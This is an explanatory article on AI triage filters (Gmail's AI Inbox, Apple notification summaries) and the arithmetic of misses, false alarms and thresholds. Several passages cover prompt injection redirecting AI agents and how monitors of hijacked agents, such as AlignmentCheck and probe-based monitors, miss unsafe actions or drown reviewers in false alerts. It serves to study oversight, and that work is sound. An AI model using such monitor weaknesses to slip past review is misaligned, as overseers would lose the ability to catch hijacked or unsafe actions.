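# Misses and False Alarms When AI Decides What People See

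## What AI triage is and the two errors it makes

AI triage is the use of an artificial intelligence system to sort incoming items, such as emails, phone alerts, news stories or records of what another AI has done, before a person looks at them. The word "triage" comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients by urgency because they cannot treat everyone at once. AI triage is used for much the same reason, since more items arrive than anyone can read. A triage filter is a system that decides which items a person sees, in what order, or in what shortened form. Flagging an item means passing it to a person as needing attention.

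Such a filter can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is an item that mattered but was not flagged. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flagged item that did not matter. Setting a given filter to flag more items produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and the two errors rarely do equal harm. A false alarm usually wastes a minute of somebody's time, while a miss may do no harm or may hide the only message about a rescheduled flight.

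Most people will first encounter AI triage in email. In January 2026 Google announced an AI Inbox for Gmail, which has 3 billion users. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, the feature filters out "clutter" and moves items such as a bill due tomorrow to the top. Google says it works out which correspondents matter most to the user from how often they exchange mail, the contacts list and relationships it can infer from the messages. Google launched summaries of long threads at the same time. In October, Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that AI Inbox was reaching English-speaking US users of Workspace, Google's version for workplaces and schools. In November, Sood (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* that thread summaries were reaching a much wider set of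 Workspace accounts.

Phones and headsets now condense alerts similarly. Apple's guide to its Vision Pro headset describes settings that summarise long or stacked notifications and move priority notifications to the top of the stack. A setting called Reduce Interruptions shows what might need immediate attention, such as a text about an early pickup from daycare, and silences what it rates as less important. When the notifications come from news apps, the summary reduces several stories to a line or two. Gadget Hacks, citing The Verge, reported that when Apple brought news summaries back in a beta release, people who switched them on saw a red warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

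In the last example, one AI monitors another. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to send mail, make payments or edit files. Instructions planted in a web page or an email can redirect the agent towards an attacker's goal. Nobody has time to read every session, so a second AI reads the record. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, gives a language model the user's task and a log of the agent's actions so far, and has the model judge whether the latest step serves some purpose other than the user's. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck and several other detectors in a set-up where an alert sends the whole session to a human analyst.

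### Filtering, ranking and summarising

These products mix three operations, and each hides things in its own way.

Filtering takes items out of view. Android Authority (2026) found in a hands-on test that AI Inbox draws only on Gmail's Primary tab, so an email that Gmail has already sorted into Promotions or Social never appears there. The reviewer liked this, and it is useful on most days, but an important email has to get past two filters. If each filter passes 95% of important mail, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 90% gets through both.

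Ranking keeps every item on the list and hides some only because people stop reading. Someone who stops after the top 66 items has, in effect, filtered out item 67, and that cut-off was set by the reader rather than the software.

An omission is a miss in which a summary leaves out something the reader needed. If the fourteenth reply in a 20-reply thread moves a deadline and the summary covers only the other nineteen, someone who reads only the summary will wrongly believe they are up to date. A summary can also err the other way and make a routine message sound urgent. Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad* advises users to check important information for accuracy. This is sound advice but hard to follow, because people use the summary to find out which information is important.

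### One filter at two settings

Suppose 10,000 items arrive each day and 20 of them matter. The base rate, the share of all items that matter, is 0.2%. The filter scores every item and flags those above a threshold. Setting A uses a low threshold and setting B a higher one.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Items that matter, flagged | 19 | 16 |
| Misses | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | about 499 | about 50 |
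| All flags | about 518 | about 66 |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 3.7% | 24% |

Recall is the share of the items that matter which the filter flags (19 of 20 in setting A). The false-alarm rate is the share of the items that don't matter which it flags (499 of 9,980). Precision is the share of flagged items that matter (19 of 518). In setting A, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but about 96% of the flags are false. People often confuse the false-alarm rate with precision and take a 5% rate to mean that 5% of the flags are false.

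B produces about 449 fewer false alarms a day than A, but three more misses. Which setting is better depends partly on the cost ratio, the number of false alarms someone judges to be as bad as one miss. By that measure, A is better if the number is above roughly 150. The choice also depends on review capacity, the number of flagged items that a person or team can check properly in a given time. At a minute per item, B takes a little over an hour a day to review and A takes more than eight and a half hours. A reviewer who works through that many items may develop alarm fatigue, which means responding to alarms more slowly, more weakly or not at all after many that needed no action.

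Some filters have no visible setting for their threshold. AlignmentCheck gives a verdict on each step an agent takes, and its released rule flags a session if any step is flagged. Whoever wrote the prompt and the rule effectively set a threshold, and a customer who installs the monitor unchanged adopts it, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

This arithmetic assumes that somebody can say which items matter, which isn't always obvious. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, studied four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre, where a nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these alerts, 49% were what security analysts call benign triggers, meaning that the rule correctly matched what it was written to detect, such as an outdated version of Java, but the organisation had a good reason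 to leave it alone. Another 27% came from attacks that failed. A vendor grading the rule would count a benign trigger as correct, but for the analyst who had to open it, it was a false alarm because it required no action. The definitions above are based on the analyst's standard, which is whether the item mattered to the person who received it.

### Why most flags are false even when the filter is good

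In setting A the filter handles 95% of the important items correctly and 95% of the unimportant ones, and still 499 of its 518 flags are false. The cause is the size of the two groups. Ninety-five per cent of 20 is a small number, and 5% of 9,980 is a large one. In general, with base rate *p*,

precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate).

The same relation is easier to see in odds. Before the filter runs, the odds that an item matters are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A flag multiplies those odds by the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. This ratio is 19 in setting A and 160 in setting B. A flag that multiplies the odds by 19 is strong evidence by most standards, but it only raises them to 19 to 499.

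For half the flags to be real, the multiplier would have to be 499, which at 95% recall requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.19%. Better recall hardly helps, since catching all 20 items would raise setting A's precision only from 3.7% to about 3.9%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 7%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument for software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging how likely something is from the evidence alone, without considering how rare it was to begin with. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits the idea to Bar-Hillel's 1980 work.

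Overall accuracy, the share of all items that a filter gets right, hides the problem. Setting A is 95% accurate and setting B about 99.5%, but a filter that flags nothing is 99.8% accurate because it gets only 20 of 10,000 items wrong. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that, for rare events in general, precision can collapse while accuracy and recall both look fine.

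Test results also mislead when the items that matter make up a larger share of the test than of the real stream. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. On a test where 16% of the items matter, a filter with setting A's recall and false-alarm rate would show a precision of 78%. On the stream of 10,000, the same filter's precision drops to 3.7%. When Abbasi and colleagues assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, one of their trained detectors produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one, even though it scored a random hijacked session higher than a random harmless one 88% of the time. AlignmentCheck, running on an openly available language model, had a precision of 9.6%, or about nine false alerts per true one. Changing only the share of difficult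 sessions among the harmless ones moved the trained detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7%, so even a precision quoted at a realistic base rate is a rough guide. Some newer tests do account for the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, reports precision at an assumed real-world rate alongside the share of bad cases missed.

Real streams can be much thinner than 2%, or than the 0.2% of the worked case. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues could connect only 0.01% of the alerts to successful attacks. For a triage filter placed on top of that stream, one alert in 10,000 would matter. Setting B's rates would then give a precision of about 1.6%, and setting A's about 0.2%. (One attack can set off many alerts, so a filter that loses an alert has not necessarily lost the attack.)

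### Why misses stay out of sight

When an AI filter raises a false alarm, the user opens the item, finds nothing important, and knows the filter was wrong. A missed item stays among those nobody opened, and the user learns of it only if harm follows or someone else brings it up, such as a colleague who calls to ask why there was no reply. Users can therefore estimate a filter's precision by noticing how many of the flagged items were worth opening. They can't estimate its recall the same way, because that requires counting items they never saw.

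When the filter switches from setting A to setting B, the user sees 90% fewer false alarms, so the filter seems much better. It also misses three more important items a day, but nothing on the screen shows this. Checking discarded items at random would not help much either. Setting B leaves about 9,934 items unflagged, four of which matter, so a user who checked 100 of them would have about a 4% chance of finding any of the four.

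The history of spam filtering shows how easily people can assume a filter works well because nobody notices its mistakes. In spam filtering, a "positive" is spam, so a "false positive" is good mail lost, which for the reader is a miss. Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) observed that users mind losing good mail much more than receiving spam, and that most filters are therefore set to lose very little of it. Users who never open their spam folder wouldn't notice if an important email went there every month, so their not checking it doesn't show that the filter is accurate. *The War Against Spam*, an account of Gmail's filtering by three Google engineers (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen), treats the fact that users rarely feel a need to check the folder as a demonstration of high precision, and it may well be right about Gmail's precision.

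Like its users, the software may learn little about its misses. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) examines systems that get corrections only on the items they selected, as happens when people never look at mail marked as spam or cannot rate documents that a search did not return. Such feedback can severely impair some standard learning methods. A triage filter that learns from its users' reactions to flags similarly gets many corrections for false alarms and almost none for misses. If its makers also rely on complaints, both influences push the threshold for flagging up, whether or not the relative harm of the two errors justifies it.

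Counting misses requires a second source of information. Yang and colleagues used reports that the supercomputing centre's staff wrote after investigating successful attacks. Eleven of these attacks fell within the period of the alert data, and four could not be detected from the network alerts. Someone studying only the alerts would have correctly concluded that the team had far too many false alarms, but could not have known about those four attacks. Few people who use an email assistant have a comparable record of the mail they never read.

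Where the threshold of any such filter should sit depends on how much harm each error does and how much the people who review its flags can check. It also matters who sets the threshold, since the company that ships the default, the person who reads the flags and the person harmed by a miss may be three different parties.

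## Theory: where the threshold should sit

The standard answer assumes a reviewer who opens every flagged item and always judges it correctly. Real reviewers get tired and make mistakes, but the simpler case shows how to derive the threshold.

Let *p* be the probability that an item matters, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_F, because with probability 1 − *p* the flag is a false alarm. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × C_M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

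*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is as bad as 150 false alarms, the threshold is 1/151, or about 0.66%, so the filter should flag many items that almost certainly don't matter. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so they can be measured in minutes, money or any other unit. Strictly, each cost is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. Reading an important message takes a minute too, so the cost of missing it is the harm done minus the minute saved. That minute is negligible when the ratio is 150 to 1, but it matters when the ratio is 3 to 1.

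This bookkeeping is easy to get wrong. A public set of loan data came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. Elkan objected that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so the two kinds of refusal can't have different costs. The threshold happens to be the same under either accounting (the bank should refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of default), but the totals are wrong, and a comparison between banks with different applicants would be too.

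### The same rule with the base rate in view

Engineers had reached an equivalent rule half a century earlier. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Their best receiver outputs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the voltage would be with a signal present than without one. The observer then picks a level above which to report a signal, taking into account how common signals are and how much each error matters. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the field to this paper and to one by Van Meter and Middleton from the same year, and cites Green and Swets's 1966 book for the ideal observer, who maximises expected gain. For a triage filter, that observer's rule is to flag an item when

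likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C_F / C_M).

In the earlier stream of 10,000 items, the first factor is 499. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an item passes the threshold only when its evidence is at least 499 times as probable if the item matters as if it doesn't. If a miss is 150 times as bad as a false alarm, about 3.3 times as probable is enough.

In Landy's example of airport baggage screening, the two factors favor opposite thresholds. Bombs are so rare that the screener should demand strong evidence before flagging a bag, but missing one is so terrible that weak evidence should be enough. Landy adds that people are poor at finding the right threshold when the base rate is far from 50%, which is a good reason to calculate it.

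When a filter moves from a stream where 0.2% of items matter to one where 2% do, the first factor in the rule drops from 499 to 49, and the evidence needed for a flag drops about tenfold. A product with one fixed cut-off on the strength of evidence can't suit both streams unless their users' cost ratios differ enough to offset the drop.

### What settings A and B imply

Setting A produces 449 more false alarms a day than setting B and prevents three misses, so it is better only if a miss is worse than about 150 false alarms. If each false alarm takes a minute to read, the user spends two and a half extra hours reading for each additional important item. That might be reasonable for letters from a hospital, but it is hard to justify for dinner invitations.

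The comparison uses only the roughly 452 items on which the settings disagree. Three of them matter, or 0.66%, the same figure the formula gives for a cost ratio of 150. A's overall precision is higher, at 3.7%, because it includes the items that B also flags. Anyone considering a lower threshold should look at the precision of the extra flags, since the average over all flags can hide very low precision among them.

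The user could also turn the filter's flags off and read nothing, or ignore the filter and read everything. The same arithmetic then divides up the possible cost ratios:

| One miss is as bad as | Cheapest of the four options |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 false alarms | Read nothing |
| 3 to 150 false alarms | Setting B |
| 150 to about 9,500 false alarms | Setting A |
| More than about 9,500 false alarms | Read everything |

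These ranges are wide, which helps people who have only a rough idea of their ratio. Someone who puts it at 20 and someone who puts it at 100 should both choose B.

A user who can set the threshold anywhere can usually do better still. Peterson and colleagues plotted the probability of detection against the probability of a false alarm at every threshold, and called the graph the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A and B are two points on this curve. If the filter ranks items sensibly, the best point is where the slope of the curve equals the likelihood ratio the rule requires. The straight line from B to A has a slope of 3.3, so a user with a cost ratio of 150 would be indifferent between A and B and better off at a point between them.

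### When review time runs short

So far we have assumed that each false alarm has the same cost however many there are. That stops being true as the number grows if a person has to check them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit as an inequality, in which the number of items times the review time per item must not exceed the time reviewers have. Setting A needs 518 minutes of review a day. A reviewer with four hours a day can't use it, even at a cost ratio of 1,000, and has to raise the threshold until at most 240 items a day clear it.

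Short of that hard limit, limited capacity gives attention a price. Every flag takes a minute that the reviewer could have spent on some other item. Call the value of that lost opportunity λ, over and above the ordinary cost of the minute, which C_F already includes. Since a flag uses the minute whether or not the item matters, the rule becomes

*p* > (C_F + λ) / (C_F + C_M).

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 300. If the reviewer has time to spare, the threshold is about 0.33%. If each minute of review displaces other work worth 2 units, the threshold triples to about 1%.

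Nobody has to know λ in advance. The reviewer can start with the most probable item and work down until time runs out, and λ can then be calculated from the last item opened. If that item had a 1% chance of mattering, one more minute of review would have brought a net gain of about 2, which a manager can compare with the cost of hiring someone.

Working down the list by probability is right only if every item has the same stakes and takes equally long to deal with. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking AI-written answers by review value, which is the probability of an error times its impact times how readily a reviewer could fix it, divided by the effort the review takes. The researchers tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value put almost the same number of wrong answers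 in front of the reviewer, but the available evidence could correct about 43 of them in the first case and about 102 in the second. However, ranking by review value left more of the severe errors unreviewed. The researchers constructed the errors and set the fixability scores themselves, so little can be inferred about the size of the gain in a real office. The idea is still sensible for an inbox, because an alarming message that the reader can do nothing about deserves less attention than a duller one with a form to sign by Friday.

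The threshold should also depend on the workload. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team that checks AI drafts while other tasks wait in line. The model's reviewer should start checking a draft only if its probability of error exceeds θ / (κK), where θ is the loss from delaying everything else in the queue, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. Above this threshold, the time spent on a draft grows with the logarithm of its risk.

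Bartolucci and Vivo then solved the model for two streams that differed only in how often risky drafts arrived. In the riskier stream, careful checking lengthened the queue, so time spent on one draft delayed more of the others, and the threshold rose from about 11% to about 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error would be checked in the safer stream but not in the riskier one. The team was far from overloaded, since it was busy only 62% of the time, up from 50%. These numbers depend on parameters they chose for illustration, but the mechanism doesn't require laziness or fatigue, and it raises the threshold just when more drafts are bad.

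### Leaving only the middle to people

Some systems use two thresholds so that a person reviews only the unclear cases. A card-fraud system, for example, might approve the clearly good payments, block the clearly bad ones and send the rest to an analyst.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to decide. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without further tests. Because tests carry risks of their own, the doctor should order one only when the probability falls between the two.

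Both thresholds follow from expected cost. Let *c* be the cost of a review, and let C_F now stand for the harm of wrongly blocking a payment. Approving automatically has an expected cost of *p* × C_M, and blocking automatically has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_F. Asking a reliable analyst makes sense when *c* is lower than both, so the analyst should see payments with

*c* / C_M < *p* < 1 − *c* / C_F.

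If a review costs 1, a missed fraud 150 and a wrongly blocked payment 20, people should review every payment with a fraud probability between 0.67% and 95%. A review is worth most at about 12%, which is C_F / (C_F + C_M), the point at which a system with no analysts would switch from approving to blocking. If a review cost more than about 18, no payment would be worth reviewing, and the system should decide everything itself.

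Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, take the number of reviews as fixed and ask which items people should review. When both errors count equally, the best choice is the items with probabilities nearest 50%. They also simulated 10,000 items under three distributions of scores and found that lowering the bottom threshold raised the number of true positives, while moving the top threshold hardly affected it. They attribute this to scores bunching near 0 and 1. A simpler reason is that their measure counts a true positive whether the system or a person confirms it, so moving the top threshold cannot change the expected total. The top threshold does control how many wrong automatic decisions go unreviewed, so a designer who watched only the number of true positives could set it too low.

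These designs depend heavily on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. Using a separate threshold for each class gave better results on remote-sensing images.

Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* corrects a different part of the medical model. In the model, a test gives a yes or no with fixed error rates, but many tests return a number, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is, so doctors who follow the model test too little. The same probably applies to analysts. An analyst who sees the filter's score and asks for less proof when it is 80% than when it is 2% gets more out of each review, which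 is a reason to send people a somewhat wider middle range of scores.

### Whether to build the cost ratio into training

A developer who knows that misses are worse can apply a higher cost ratio during training or afterwards. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are on labelled examples. The developer can multiply the loss on the important examples by the cost ratio, so that training penalises misses more heavily. Or the developer can train the model without this weighting and then apply the cost ratio to its probabilities.

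Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Misaligned by Design*, treating an error on one chosen class as 99 times as bad as an error on any other. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which weighted training tries to minimise, and by the value of the final classifications.

In the first application, deep neural networks diagnosed chest X-rays. Autor and colleagues gave extra weight to four conditions in turn, each making up between 0.3% and 10.5% of the training data. In another version, they weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency. In the second application, transformers classified the small photographs in CIFAR, a standard image collection, with extra weight on the hardest class (cats in the ten-class version and maple trees in the hundred-class version). Autor and colleagues trained each model five times. The table shows the average advantage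 of adjusting after training over weighted training.

| Class with extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss | Gain in value of classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| All X-ray classes, by inverse frequency | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Cats | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Weighted training did worse than later adjustment every time, even on the measure it was meant to optimize. Except for infiltration, the worst of the five runs with later adjustment beat the best of the five with weighted training. It was still necessary to account for how serious each kind of error is, either in training or afterward, because a model with neither weights nor adjustment did worse than the weighted one.

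Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two effects of the loss. It determines how the model should answer given what it has learned, and how much the model gains by learning more. A weight of 99 has the right effect on the answers. If the evidence supports a 10% chance of pneumonia, the weighted answer is about 92%, and if it supports 50%, the weighted answer is 99%. But because those answers are so close together, telling a 10% case from a 50% case hardly reduces the loss, so training does little to improve the model's ability to tell them apart. Without weights, the answers are 10% and 50%, and telling the two cases apart reduces the loss much more.

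The argument is incomplete for the streams that triage filters handle. Autor and colleagues note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and in a stream where one item in 500 matters, most probabilities are extreme. We therefore can't tell from theory alone which method will perform better on such a stream. Somewhat reassuringly, pneumonia showed the largest gain of the X-ray classes, though it made up only 0.3% of the training data.

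Two applications can't settle the question for email or for monitors of AI agents. Both used images and a single ratio of 99 to 1. Neither involved text, a changing stream or a language model that works from a written prompt, which may have no training loss to weight. Final decisions improved far less than the loss did, and in two of the seven rows they didn't improve at all. The experiments measured how well the models did, not how much the loss rewarded learning, so weighting may have hurt training in some other way.

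The practical advice predates the explanation and has support beyond these tests. Elkan worked out how to change a training set so that a learner with a built-in threshold of 50% behaves as if the threshold were lower. For a cost ratio of 150, the developer would keep only one in 150 of the unimportant examples. Elkan then argued that such rebalancing has little effect on two common kinds of learner, decision trees and Bayesian classifiers, and recommended training on the data as given and setting the threshold afterwards. This also lets one model serve users with different cost ratios, while a weighted model needs retraining for each ratio.

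### Where the numbers come from

Someone has to judge how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, because data on a filter's accuracy can't settle it. Law and contract partly determine who makes that judgement, and it can decide the result. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of when an AI agent's guard should refer actions to a person, treated missing an action that the guard should have blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The policy that scored best was to refer everything, which the study attributes to the chosen ratio, adding that a less extreme one would have changed the answer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) handled the problem better by repeating its tests on fraud alerts at one-fifth of its main ratio and at five times it. A recommendation that holds across a 25-fold range is much more useful than one that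 holds at a single ratio.

A single ratio also cannot fit items whose errors do different amounts of harm. In Elkan's card-payment example, wrongly refusing a customer costs $20, correctly refusing a fraud brings a benefit of $20, approving a fraud loses the whole amount, and approving a good payment earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for software that reads figures off financial documents, where a human check is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of the check divided by the loss from the error, plus the error rate that remains after the check. An email filter that uses one cut-off for newsletters and court summonses makes the same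 kind of mistake. Avoiding it means estimating the harm of missing each message as well as the chance that it matters, and the harm may be harder to estimate.

The rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the items scored at 1% matter. If a filter's odds are twice what they should be, the effect is the same as doubling the cost ratio, without anyone having decided to do so. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read the internal activity of language-model agents. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% to 20.0%. Another monitor scored a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time, yet at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the test as too small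 to settle the monitors' quality, but it does show that a good ranking does not guarantee good detection at a particular threshold.

A false-alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per step or per session. If errors are independent and one flagged step is enough to flag a session, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of steps will wrongly flag about 40% of harmless ten-step sessions. Certifying a low rate also takes many cases. Gao calculates that certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. The same formula gives about 600 for setting B's rate of 0.5%.

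A filter with bad probabilities may still rank items well. Elkan points out that this is typical of one simple kind of Bayesian classifier, and suggests finding the threshold by experiment instead of trusting the formula. The comparison of A and B works this way, since it uses only counts of misses and false alarms. But counting the misses around a threshold of 0.66% would mean reading about 150 unflagged items to find each one that mattered.

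## Theory: when extra flags make the reviewer less reliable

A flag prevents a miss only if the person who opens the item recognises that it matters. In the calculations so far, reviewers always did, however many flags they got. Suppose instead that a reviewer recognises 95% of the important items among setting B's 66 flags but only 70% of those among setting A's 518. The reviewer would then catch fewer important items a day with A, the more sensitive setting (70% of 19, or 13.3), than with B (95% of 16, or 15.2).

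These reviewer rates are illustrative and don't come from experiments, though experiments on vigilance make some decline plausible. Extra flags do harm mainly by making the reviewer miss important items that were already flagged. Moving from B to A adds three important items, and a reviewer who catches 70% finds 2.1 of them. But the same reviewer overlooks four more of the 16 items that B had already flagged than they would under B.

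A catches more than B again once its reviewer recognises more than 80% of the real items, since 80% of 19 is 15.2. Even then, each additional catch costs more false alarms than before:

| Share of real items recognised in setting A | Items caught | Difference from B | A is better if one miss is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18.05 | +2.85 | about 158 false alarms |
| 90% | 17.1 | +1.9 | about 236 false alarms |
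| 85% | 16.15 | +0.95 | about 473 false alarms |
| 80% | 15.2 | 0 | no number is high enough |
| 70% | 13.3 | −1.9 | no number is high enough |

With a perfect reviewer, a lower threshold is always justified if misses are bad enough relative to false alarms, but this isn't true in the last two rows. Someone who thinks a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should still choose B over A if the reviewer's rate falls to 70%, because B has fewer misses.

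### The alarm and the person as one detector

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied this problem in factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts an operator, who then checks the data and decides what to do. They modelled the alarm and the operator as a single detection system with two noisy, partly correlated sources of evidence. They showed that the threshold designers usually pick, which gives the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms, is not the best one for the pair, because performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's strategy. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by setting the alarm to suit the operator's workload. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, also cite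 this analysis as showing that the pair may do better than the operator alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

The operator's strategy can depend on the alarm's threshold for reasons other than fatigue. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, explain a model by Robinson and Sorkin in which the person requires less evidence after an alarm than after silence. If the two errors are equally bad, the best standard after an alarm is a likelihood ratio of (1 − precision) / precision. This is about 3 for B's flags and 26 for A's, so a sensible reviewer should want evidence about eight times as strong before acting on a flag in setting A as in setting B.

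As a rough illustration, suppose the reviewer's impressions of important and unimportant items follow two bell curves of equal width, three standard deviations apart, and that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. The reviewer would then recognise 87% of the real items in B and 66% in A, catching 13.9 in B and 12.5 in A. The rate is lower in A because the reviewer has learned that most of A's flags are false and acts on that knowledge, not because of fatigue or inattention.

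The result reverses if the reviewer also treats a miss as 150 times as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer then recognises at least 98% of the real items in either setting, and A catches 18.6 while B catches 16.0. The reviewer would also act needlessly on about 89 of A's false alarms each day. So the result depends on whether the reviewer and the designer use the same cost ratio. A company that lowers the threshold because misses are disastrous, and then criticises reviewers for every needless escalation, may end up with more misses than before.

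Real reviewers probably change their standards less than this. Bartlett and McCarley note that people in earlier studies moved their thresholds in the right direction, but not as far as they should have under the model. A reviewer who reads the same email as the filter may also repeat some of its mistakes, which is why Sorkin and Woods allowed the two sources of evidence to be correlated.

There is also an argument for more flags. Wickens and Colcombe use Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is leaving things alone when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, but misses reduce reliance, so an operator whose alarm often misses things keeps checking the raw data and neglects other work. Their cockpit experiments led them to favour some extra false alarms over extra misses. This argument is strongest where checking the raw data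 is practical. A pilot can glance at a traffic display, but few people can look through the 9,934 items that setting B leaves unflagged each day.

### When the sender pays only for misses

So far, whoever sets the threshold has wanted the reviewer to catch as much as possible. A bank that reports suspicious payments to the government has different incentives. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that can pay to monitor a payment and receives an imperfect signal, high or low, of whether the payment is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for a needless report.

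A bank that monitors will therefore report whenever the expected fine is higher than the cost of filing. Suppose a low signal still leaves a 1-in-1,000 chance of laundering, the government would uncover one in ten such cases, and filing costs $50. Once the fine exceeds $500,000, the bank should report even payments it thinks are almost certainly innocent. This is the same reasoning as in the earlier threshold rule, except that the bank considers only its own costs and ignores the time of the investigator who reads the report.

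In the model, the bank doesn't monitor at all when fines are very low. If filing is expensive enough relative to monitoring, a middle range of fines leads the bank to monitor and report only high signals, which is the best outcome. Above that range, the bank reports everything, and the government learns nothing from a report. In the terms used earlier, a flag from setting B multiplies the odds that an item matters by 160, while a flag attached to every item multiplies them by 1. The chance of a successful prosecution falls back to what it would be without fines, but society is worse off because the bank still spends money on monitoring and filing. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue first rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up.

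Takáts proposes lowering fines or charging a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole. The fee matters because if filing is too cheap, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. That is worrying for AI filters, since another flag costs the filter's maker almost nothing. The model also implies that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the government investigates harder and uncovers more of what banks failed to report, so the same fine puts more pressure on them.

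The government in this model never gets tired or careless, so the whole loss comes from reports that carry no information. The loss also depends on each report being a plain yes or no. If a filter attached its score to each flag, a reader could start with the highest scores even if the filter flagged everything. This would avoid most of the problem, as long as a maker who fears blame for misses doesn't inflate the scores too.

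Evidence from actual banks is mixed. Takáts found US trends consistent with the model, but *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* puts fatigue directly into the model. Its author labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many hard cases: 42 were safe, 52 needed a person's approval and 31 should have been blocked. A guard gives each action a risk score and either lets it run or escalates it to a reviewer. The study assumes these costs:

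| Correct label | Cost of letting it run | Cost of escalating it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

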